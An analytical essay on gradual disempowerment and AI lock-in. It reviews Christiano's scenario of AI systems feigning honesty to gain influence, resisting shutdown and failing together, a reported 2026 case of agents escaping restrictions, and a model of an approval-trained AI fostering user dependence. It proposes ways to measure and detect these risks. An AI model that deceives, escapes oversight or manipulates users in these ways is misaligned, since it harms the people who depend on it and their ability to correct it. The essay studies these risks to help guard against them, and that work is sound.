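In aviation, repairing the causes of small failures also makes large failures rarer. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that repairing AI systems could instead leave people without a warning. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever behavior scores well. A system that sought influence for itself would also score well, because doing the job properly is a good way to get more responsibility. Some of these systems would misbehave early and obviously. An automated company might steal its customers' money, or a policing system might resist officials' attempts to switch it off.

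People would fix these failures as they came up. They might understand the general danger, but its size would be hard to judge and reducing it would be expensive, so they would probably wait for a clear warning before doing much. Christiano adds that if people do well at stopping small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Meanwhile, automation would continue until society could no longer recover from many systems failing together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then set off such a failure. Systems that had behaved well to gain influence would now have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate.

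Repairs can also favor systems that hide their faults. Christiano argues that if people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest and simple, seeming honest and simple becomes the best way to gain influence. Systems would then be likely to behave well for a long time whether or not they were safe.

Part of the argument holds even if AI systems have no goals. Suppose a town runs ten services on AI, such as water, payroll and traffic lights. Each service fails on one day in 100, independently of the others, and the staff can run any three by hand at once. In five years the town will see about 180 failures and almost certainly cope with all of them, because four or more services would fail on the same day only about once in 1,400 years.

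Now suppose all ten services rely on the same AI model, and each year there is a one in ten chance of a fault or attack that takes them all down at once. The town has a 59% chance of getting through five years without one. If it does, its record will look like the safe town's, with about 180 failures and 180 recoveries. An inspector who began by thinking the town was equally likely to be safe or exposed should now put the chance that it is exposed at about 37%. That change comes entirely from the five years without a shared failure, because the 180 recoveries were equally likely in both towns. If the town had automated only three services, its staff could have coped even with a shared failure.

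Shared failures are a realistic worry. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available AI models could power a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. The worm could also change its strategy as it spread. But a demonstration doesn't show how often such a worm would succeed against defended systems, or how many it would disable at once.

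Christiano's post also describes a slower failure that is closer to gradual disempowerment. Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, and worse at the goals behind them, such as preventing crime. For a while, people notice the difference and choose better measures. Later, a police force run this way might improve the record of harm by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures.

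Readers of the post disagreed about what this implied for the present. The researcher Carl Shulman expected the outcome to be extreme one way or the other. In his view, if people have reasonably trustworthy AI, they will use it to build better AI and to undo things like social media feeds designed to maximize clicks. If they have lost the power to reverse such things, they will go on to lose nearly all control of the future. Moderate outcomes would then be rare, and a moderate record today would be weak evidence of which extreme is coming. A major success in reversing an existing harm with AI's help would be better evidence.

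Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked whether the post described the future or just "current events being a general gradual collapse". He thought that institutions had already lost much of their ability to pursue anything that short-term feedback cannot measure, and that existing machine learning had made this much worse. He would therefore not call the record mild. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, was less worried. He argued that people and companies have always sought influence and chased what is easy to measure, and that others have usually managed to keep this in check to some degree. He saw no clear reason to expect AI to make it worse. Christiano replied that much of machine learning consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, which favors easily measured goals more strongly than human organizations do.

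Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned the final collapse. He argued that the AI systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He compared the collapse to all the world's leaders launching coups on the same day. The world might not recover, but this is very unlikely because the leaders have no way to coordinate it and little to gain. Another commenter, Wei Dai, answered that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period in the early twentieth century without much coordination. His example shows that a shared opportunity can be enough to cause simultaneous power grabs, but it leaves open whether AI systems would have such an opportunity.

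Christiano's own forecast was less gloomy than the post. He wrote in the comments that people avoid catastrophe in his median outcome, but he also expected the period in which they could still change course to be short, perhaps a few years. If so, most of the informative evidence would arrive when people had the least time to use it.

### Correction as evidence of resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor treat a long run of corrected failures as the best available evidence about how societies will handle the next one. They favor policies that build resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm, including shocks that nobody predicted. Their main example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* is computer security. The internet let worms spread around the world and do billions of dollars of damage. Access to the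 internet stayed open while software companies improved browsers and operating systems, issued fixes faster and paid outsiders to report flaws.

Defenders also adapted to automated tools that search software for weaknesses on a scale no human could match. Anyone has been able to download these tools for years, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. According to the essay, such transitions were still painful. Attackers briefly had a complete advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

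This history partly answers the worry about dependence. People came to depend much more on the internet while they were learning to defend it, and few would now want to go back, so dependence and resilience can grow together. But worms come from identifiable attackers, and their victims know they have been attacked and will pay for protection. A gradual loss of public influence may have no attacker, and many of the people affected might be pleased with the services they were getting. *AI as Normal Technology* presented resilience mainly as a defense against possible catastrophes, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that it should have been clearer about diffuse risks.

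Both sides gained new evidence in summer 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their restrictions and attacked other organizations' systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that these incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behavior shows up in weak forms before strong ones. The public learned of the attacks while such agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and it reacted fiercely.

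If misbehaving AI systems could hide perfectly from the start, nobody would have seen these incidents, so they count against the most alarming version of Christiano's argument. They count less against the argument as he made it, because he also expected early, clumsy failures that people would notice and fix. If the continuity hypothesis is right, more capable agents will cause somewhat larger incidents that people can still detect, whereas if Christiano is right, visible incidents could become rarer as developers fix the failures they notice, while the danger grows.

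Kapoor and Narayanan also list their own mistakes. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as computer security. These concessions weaken their earlier argument that organizations test systems carefully before trusting them with much, because the companies that failed to take precautions were among the best informed in the world about what their systems could do.

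Correcting AI's failures can also lead people to rebuild their work around it, which a count of corrections leaves out. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, starts with Waymo, which spent more than a decade carefully developing self-driving taxis within limited areas. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg thinks today's AI agents are too unreliable to be entrusted with much, which protects people from a sudden takeover. Making them reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around them, which worries him more than a rebellion.

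A successful repair would be good evidence that people can fix that kind of fault, but it would also give them a reason to delegate more. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 10% of the housing cases it decides for a town, and officials let it handle only 100 cases a year. After improvements, it makes mistakes in 1%, and they let it handle all 5,000. Its mistakes rise from 10 to 50 a year, although each case it handles is much less likely to go wrong. If the officials who could decide cases by hand then leave, the town will be less able to cope without the system, even though the system has become more accurate.

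Past resilience also took effort that people may not make again. The essay on government intervention calls policy responses in the United States underwhelming and describes schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) value institutions as a source of stability but want them seriously reformed, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Their case is therefore that societies can keep correcting failures if they invest in doing so. It gives less support to the inference from the past record that corrections will continue without that investment.

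### Could anything count against the lock-in argument?

If mild harms never count as evidence against lock-in, because its early stages would also be mild, critics can fairly ask what evidence would. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some AI risks to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or one, and further measurements settled it. They call this kind of risk speculative, meaning that observation or research could show it to be zero. They apply the term to AI systems that catastrophically pursue the wrong goals, not to lock-in. But a version of the lock-in argument that fits every possible observation would be harder to test than the asteroid estimate, because astronomers knew what to measure.

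Ngo made this kind of complaint when he reread Christiano's post about a year later. He wrote that the description of automated systems going wrong one after another "doesn't constrain my expectations" about what those systems would be doing. The description also did not distinguish shocks that people could recover from from those they could not, and it left open whether AI systems would need to control armies, or only power stations, for the failure to be permanent. Ngo lowered his estimate of the scenario's probability.

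If graver harms would have been evidence for lock-in, their absence must be at least slight evidence against it, which rules out the most extreme form of the lock-in argument. In the first calculation above, the chance of graver harms by now was 0.10 if lock-in is coming and 0.05 if it isn't. Their appearance would have raised the probability of lock-in from 10% to about 18%, so their absence lowers it to 9.5%. The decrease is small because seeing only mild harms by now was likely either way. Likewise, if a single episode such as Albania's appointment of an AI minister is a warning sign, then every year in which no other government does the same should be slightly reassuring.

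The charge is also stronger against writers on lock-in as a group than against any one of them. Between them, they have predicted a boom followed by a collapse in wages, a disaster without medium-sized warnings, and a decline that is already visible. Almost any record fits one of these predictions, so the group deserves little credit when one does. But a writer who defends only one of them risks being wrong, and can claim support if it comes true.

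The best reply is that researchers can better test the lock-in hypothesis by looking for the intermediate changes it predicts than by measuring the severity of harm. Asbestos can cause a cancer that usually appears several decades after exposure, so a worker who breathed in the fibers in 1950 and felt healthy in 1960 had not shown that asbestos was safe. Doctors could still test whether it was dangerous by examining people exposed in earlier decades and looking for scarring in the lungs of those who did not yet have cancer. No society relied heavily on AI decades ago, so researchers have no earlier group to examine. But the lock-in hypothesis predicts intermediate changes, like the scarring. As AI takes over more work, people should become less able to do that work unaided, and governments should rely less on income from human labor. If AI came to do most office work and neither change followed,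 that would seriously weaken the hypothesis, however mild or severe the harms had been.

Defenders of this reply have to say which changes they expect, and roughly when, before the evidence comes in. They also have to stop citing each mild but striking episode as support.

The reassured side's view would also be impossible to refute if it counted every corrected failure as evidence of resilience and every uncorrected one as a problem that institutions have not got to yet. The continuity hypothesis can be refuted, by a large AI disaster with no smaller failures of the same kind before it. But a test that requires a disaster is of little use to people who want to prevent one, so those who rely on continuity also need to say what they would expect to see earlier.

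## Which observations could give warning

Two people run up the same stairs, and both reach a pulse of 150. One pulse returns to normal after three minutes and the other after fifteen. A doctor who looked only at the peak would miss this difference, although a slow recovery can be a sign of heart disease. Ecologists and climate scientists have similarly tried to use recovery times to find out whether a lake or a climate is close to a sudden change. If this also worked for institutions that rely on AI, researchers could learn something from their recovery times that they couldn't learn by counting mild harms.

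### Recovery time near a threshold

In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the theory of systems that change abruptly when they pass a threshold, such as a clear lake that turns murky once enough fertilizer has washed into it. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, such changes may be difficult or impossible to undo in any useful time. Many of these systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach the threshold, because the forces that return them to normal get weaker. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

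Suppose an office usually has no backlog, but each public holiday leaves it with a few extra cases. The staff clear them by working a little harder. If the backlog ever passed some threshold B, however, overworked staff would start to quit and the backlog would grow by itself. A simple equation with this property is

change in backlog per week = −0.001 × backlog × (B − backlog)

The backlog shrinks when it is below B and grows when it is above B. When the backlog is very small, the term in brackets is almost equal to B, so it shrinks at a rate of about 0.001 × B per week. The time it takes to halve is 0.69 divided by that rate. The table shows what happens if budget cuts lower B year after year.

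| Backlog at which staff start to quit (B) | Recovery rate per week | Time to clear half of a small backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 5 days |
| 500 | 0.5 | 10 days |
| 200 | 0.2 | 24 days |
| 100 | 0.1 | 49 days |

Recovery after each holiday now takes ten times as long as before. An inspector would notice this by timing the recovery but not by counting cases, because every holiday still leaves the same few.

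Small shocks hit most systems all the time, so researchers can look for slow recovery in ordinary records without waiting for holidays. About 37% of a small backlog remains after a week when B is 1,000, compared with about 90% when B is 100. Each week therefore resembles the one before more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The backlog also varies more, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. Climate scientists have found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past.

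### How the signal can fail

A large enough shock can push a system past a threshold that it was not approaching, with no slowing beforehand. Sudden changes can also happen purely by chance, and *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that these give no warning. Even a system that is approaching a threshold may not show the usual signals, as Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos demonstrated in fairly simple ecosystem models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (2013). The slowing may affect only some kinds of disturbance. In a fish population, for instance, it might affect only the balance between young and adult fish, and a biologist who counted all the fish together would miss it. To know what to measure, the biologist would need to understand the system's structure in detail, and people often gain that understanding only after a collapse.

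False alarms are also common. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signals but never change abruptly.

Studying only systems that collapsed can also make warning signs look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so the population was never drifting toward a threshold, but some simulated populations still died out by chance. When they examined 266 of these, they found that rising variation and autocorrelation before the end were more likely than in the simulated populations as a whole. A population that dies out by chance has to suffer many losses in quick succession, and such a run of losses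 resembles slow recovery. Someone who had raised the alarm at the time would still have been wrong, because most populations in that position would have recovered.

The title refers to a criminal case in California. An expert calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. In 1968 the state's supreme court reversed the conviction because, among millions of people, an innocent person might also match. Likewise, a chance collapse is rare in any one population, but a researcher who searches a long record for collapses will find the rare cases.

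The eight climate records have this weakness, because researchers picked them knowing that an abrupt change had followed. Anyone who studied only government agencies that had lost control of their AI systems would make the same mistake. Boettiger and Hastings say researchers can avoid it by observing many similar systems, including ones that do not collapse. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), they also recommend working out how many collapses a test would miss and how many false alarms it would raise. A more sensitive test misses fewer collapses but raises more false alarms, and with too little data no level of sensitivity works well. Lakes are among the best-studied systems with thresholds, but the signals often work poorly even there, as the title of *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* indicates.

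Lock-in may not involve critical slowing down. In the example of the 100 firms, suppose the discount had ended after 5 firms had bought the AI system, or after 19. In both cases, any buyer that reconsidered would have switched back at once, so an observer would have seen no slowing just before the tipping point. An observer would see slowing if firms reacted more slowly when they had less to gain. The first firm to switch back would gain 1.6 if there were 5 buyers but only 0.2 if there were 19, so it might take eight times as long to act in the second case.

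Recovery times can mislead in other ways. A quick recovery may depend entirely on the AI coming back, as in the earlier example of the benefits office. The average recovery time can also rise because an office has become safer. Suppose an office has 100 failures a year, 90 of which take a day to fix and 10 of which take 20 days. The average is 2.9 days. If the office learns to prevent the 90 easy failures, the average rises to 20 days. Researchers should therefore compare recovery from the same kind of failure each time.

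### Measuring influence directly

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's influence in each of the three systems. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that AI creates and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. For states, they suggest the complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They present these measures as a research agenda and do not give current values.

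The share of tasks that machines do would probably give better warning than AI's share of GDP, though it is harder to measure. National accounts mostly divide income between labor and capital, and AI's earnings are mixed in with capital's. Statistical offices could separate them, but they would still be measuring AI's earnings rather than how much work it does. If a lawyer charges $1,000 for a contract that an AI system drafted for $2, AI's share of the $1,000 could be as low as 0.2%. In the earlier illustration of how wages collapse, AI's share of income would stay at zero until machines were doing about 90% of the tasks.

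Unsupervised spending is easier to define. A company might let an AI system order supplies costing up to $500 without approval, then raise the limit to $5,000 and later to $50,000. Accountants could record the limit, whether managers ever lowered it, and the yearly total spent without approval. They would also need to look for large purchases that the system had split into many small ones. Banks and card companies could collect similar figures for whole countries if software had to identify itself when starting a payment.

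Major decisions are harder to count. Most official surveys ask only whether a business uses AI. Statistical offices could also ask who proposed and who approved the last large investment or round of hiring. But a board that approved every proposal from an AI system would still appear to be making every decision, so it would help to ask how many proposals the board rejected and whether the firm then followed the board's choice.

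The people who disagree about today's mild harms should expect different results from these measures:

| Measure | If today's harms are the start of lock-in | If today's record reveals little either way | If institutions keep correcting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending without approval | Managers raise limits and hardly ever lower them, even after losses | Limits stay low until AI is much more capable, then may rise quickly | Managers raise limits for reliable systems and lower them after losses |
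| Major decisions made mainly by AI | The share grows and firms seldom take decisions back | The share stays small until AI can run most of a firm | The share grows slowly, and firms take decisions back after failures |
| Effect of public opinion on policy | It is already falling where governments rely most on AI | It changes little until governments need fewer workers and taxpayers | It shows no lasting fall |

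The predictions in the middle column are the hardest to test soon, because they mostly concern a time when AI is much more capable.

Kulveit and colleagues propose the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. It is easy to measure, since anyone can count words and cross-references in published statutes. But laws were growing longer before AI, and an AI system can explain a long law to a citizen. A more direct test would give people a new law and a realistic case and ask them to work out, without AI, what the law requires. If fewer succeeded each year, citizens would be losing the ability to check what an AI adviser told them.

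Political scientists have already tried to measure whether public opinion affects policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public preferences with outcomes on 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They reported that average citizens had little independent effect after controlling for the preferences of affluent people and organized interests. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. Public influence is therefore difficult to measure even without AI, but repeating such a study with the same method would at least give researchers one of their few comparisons with the years before AI.

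Measures of AI's influence on culture depend on whether researchers count what AI produces or what people consume. If AI made 90% of new songs but those songs accounted for only 2% of listening, its effect on musical culture could still be small. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as made by AI. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup #2* notes that at least six AI or AI-assisted artists entered the Billboard charts within two months, but that people had still written the lyrics for all the major successes.

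### Collecting warning signs

Raymond Douglas, a coauthor of the disempowerment paper, writes the roundups, which gather striking episodes from the news without waiting for official measures. Their best-known example is Albania's AI minister, Diella. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that a state agency built the system with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and that it later received ministerial rank. It began as a chatbot that helped citizens use government websites. In the second roundup, Douglas reports that Prime Minister Edi Rama announced Diella was "pregnant with 83 children", meaning assistants that would keep records of parliamentary sessions and advise members on how to react. Douglas found the wording gimmicky and was unsure how seriously to take it, but hoped to follow the case.

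Diella's later history is more about people allegedly abusing power than about machines gaining it. In January 2026, *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) called Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. *Albania's AI Turn* (Hasanaliaj, 2026) asked who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. Diella was supposed to prevent corruption in public tenders, but by its first anniversary in September, the agency that had built it was under investigation for allegedly rigging them, according to *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026).

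Rama was still defending the project that month. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) quotes him telling the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. In an October opinion piece, *Kryeministri po e kupton çfarë është Diella*, Gëllçi welcomed signs that Rama was coming to understand what Diella is, but the piece does not establish that the government has changed its policy.

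The case fits more than one view of lock-in. The government gave an AI system a ministerial title and kept defending it through a scandal, which could be a small example of an arrangement that people find hard to abandon. But investigators were still able to examine the agency behind it, and journalists criticized the project openly. The title also does not show how much authority Diella has, and ordinary purchasing software that officials never question could have more. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many contracts Diella has awarded, who chose the criteria, and what happens when an official disagrees with it.

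Collections like Douglas's are most useful for finding things to study. Medicine has a similar practice. In 1961 the Australian doctor William McBride wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* about severe birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. The letter was alarming because it included a base rate. About 1.5% of all babies had birth defects, compared with almost 20% of babies exposed to the drug. If McBride had only described several affected babies, readers could not have told whether the number was unusual.

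The roundups have no such base rate. Suppose 1,000 government agencies consider giving an AI system final authority over some decision. 960 refuse, 40 agree, and 30 of the 40 later take the authority back. A reader who hears only about the 40 agreements will see 40 warning signs, whether 10 of the changes last or all of them do.

Douglas includes some contrary evidence. Douglas promised "rare glimmers of hope" in the first roundup, and the second mentions a Utah law against legal personhood for AI. It also reports that the consulting firm Deloitte was repaying the Australian government $440,000 after submitting a report with invented references. But nobody searches for such cases as thoroughly as for the alarming ones. A fairer register would begin with a fixed sample, perhaps 200 agencies chosen at random, and record every year whether each had given AI more authority, taken some back or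 changed nothing. It could also test Douglas's prediction that smaller countries will bring AI into government faster. Albania, a small country that adopted AI early, fits that prediction, but a single case cannot confirm it.

### An index of reliance on advice

Two papers from 2026 try to state more precisely what people lose when they come to depend on AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) considers an AI that can only give advice, which the user is always free to ignore. In Oberman's example, a driver asks for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and after a year can no longer reconstruct the route alone.

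The central quantity, ε, is the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. It changes with each exchange:

next ε = (1 − decay) × ε + growth × (1 − ε)

Reliance fades when the AI does nothing to encourage it and grows when messages flatter users or make them dependent. Suppose developers have trained the AI to win as much approval as possible. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds dependence immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points because it is slightly less helpful. But it also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, and because users who rely on the AI rate it more highly, this adds 0.01 points in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before.

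In a 15-round conversation, a first message that builds dependence brings the AI 0.097 points over the remaining 14 rounds, less than it loses by sending the message. In a 16-round conversation, the message brings 0.102 points, so the AI gains by making the user dependent. With no limit on length and no decay, the best strategy is to send such messages for 64 rounds, until the user follows about 47% of the advice, and then stop. A 15-round safety test would find nothing wrong with this AI. The numbers are only illustrative, but a harm could depend more on the length of a relationship than on any single answer.

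Oberman combines the losses in an index:

disempowerment = ground already lost + control no longer guaranteed − benefit of good advice

Suppose a nurse follows an AI's advice to leave her profession, although she would rather have stayed. Even if she ignored all advice from tomorrow, she would still be out of her job. If she now follows most of the AI's suggestions, she can also no longer be sure of reaching her goals if its advice turns bad. If the advice is good, the last term reduces her score. A cap on ε would limit how much control she could lose in future but would not give her back her job.

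To estimate ε, researchers need to know what people would have done without the advice. In a random sample of cases, officials could write down their own decision before seeing the AI's. Suppose they disagree with the AI in 100 of 1,000 cases each year, and switch to the AI's decision in 30 of those cases in the first year and 80 in the fifth. The estimate of ε rises from 0.3 to 0.8, while the share of final decisions that match the AI's rises only from 93% to 98%. Researchers would also have to check who was right in the disputed cases, since officials may be deferring more because the AI has improved.

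Oberman's index omits several things that matter for lock-in: loss of skill through lack of practice, changes in what people want, and cases where someone uses advice to form a different plan of their own. It also covers only one person and one adviser. Oberman says the guarantee does not extend to a whole civilization, because the officials who are supposed to enforce a cap on ε might not keep it in place if they rely on AI themselves.

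### Rates of detection and recovery

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong. It treats the chance of avoiding a permanent loss of agency as a separate quantity. A patient under anesthesia has almost no influence over events but will very probably regain it within hours. A society might be in the opposite position, with people still making most decisions while losing the skills and institutions they would need to recover from a mistake. A survey of current influence would not detect that loss.

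Neither quantity has a calibrated scale, and the paper estimates no values. It suggests that researchers instead measure narrower rates: how often people detect a given kind of dangerous behavior in time, how often they then stop it, and how often they recover from a disruption. Suppose an agency detects 90% of serious AI errors in time and stops 80% of those. It then stops 72% of all the errors, and the other 28% cause some disruption. If it recovers fully from three quarters of those disruptions within a year, the effects of 7% of the original errors last longer.

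To estimate such rates, researchers have to specify the errors, the system, the period and what counts as success. They also have to include false alarms and cases in which nobody could try to intervene. The 7% would not measure permanent harm or how often a whole society could recover. But if the rates got worse year after year, researchers would have found a weakness before a disaster.

### What fieldworkers could record

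Much of this information exists only inside workplaces. A contract may give officials the right to overrule an AI system, but an outsider cannot tell from the contract whether they have the time and knowledge to do it. The officials in the Dutch benefits affair, for instance, had little basis for questioning the algorithm's choices. Researchers who returned to the same offices every year could watch officials make decisions, interview former staff, and ask what happened the last time someone overruled the system.

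The table shows what they might find in one benefits office. The numbers are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints per 1,000 decisions | 8 | 5 |
| Officers with the right to overrule the AI | 20 | 20 |
| Time an officer needs to justify overruling it | 5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Deliberate test errors that officers catch, out of 50 | 40 | 15 |
| Officers who can decide a case unaided | 20 | 6 |
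| Time needed to replace the AI | 3 months | 18 months |

The officers now catch far fewer errors, and the office would need much longer to change course, even though complaints have fallen and the officers have kept all their formal authority.

Researchers would insert the test errors into the AI's recommendations and correct any that officers missed before those errors affected an applicant. The results would supply the rates of detection and intervention that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls for. Testing one office would reveal only large changes in these rates. If its officers caught 40 of 50 test errors one year and 36 of 50 the next, chance could easily explain the difference. A fall from 80% to 72% across 40 similar offices, each tested with 50 errors a year, would be hard to explain by chance.

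The time needed to replace a system is harder to establish, because managers may guess. Fieldworkers could ask an office to process a sample of last year's cases with a rival system, and another sample by hand. They should record the two results separately, since an office that can change suppliers may still be unable to do without AI. They should also find out who can order a replacement. In some offices the manager could do it, while in others a ministry, a court or the supplier would have to agree.

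To avoid the selection problem, researchers should choose the offices before anyone knows how they will turn out, and keep following those that abandon AI or never adopt it. Some offices will probably lose the ability to replace their systems during the study. Researchers could then check whether recovery times, deference to the AI or missed errors changed beforehand, and whether the same changes occurred in offices that kept the ability. Early warning can be tested this way because there are many offices to compare, which is not possible with a single human civilization.

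Fieldwork has its own weaknesses. Officers may check the AI more carefully while a researcher is watching, and the agencies with the most to hide may refuse access. A ten-year study could also finish too late to be useful if AI keeps improving quickly. Researchers could get earlier results by comparing offices that adopted AI in different years and publishing annually, although early adopters may differ from late ones in other ways.

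They would also have to look at the offices together. Suppose each of 60 offices has a credible plan to replace its AI system within three months, and every plan relies on the same contractor, which can help only two offices at a time. Any one office could recover on schedule, but if all 60 needed to replace their systems at once, the last would wait more than seven years.
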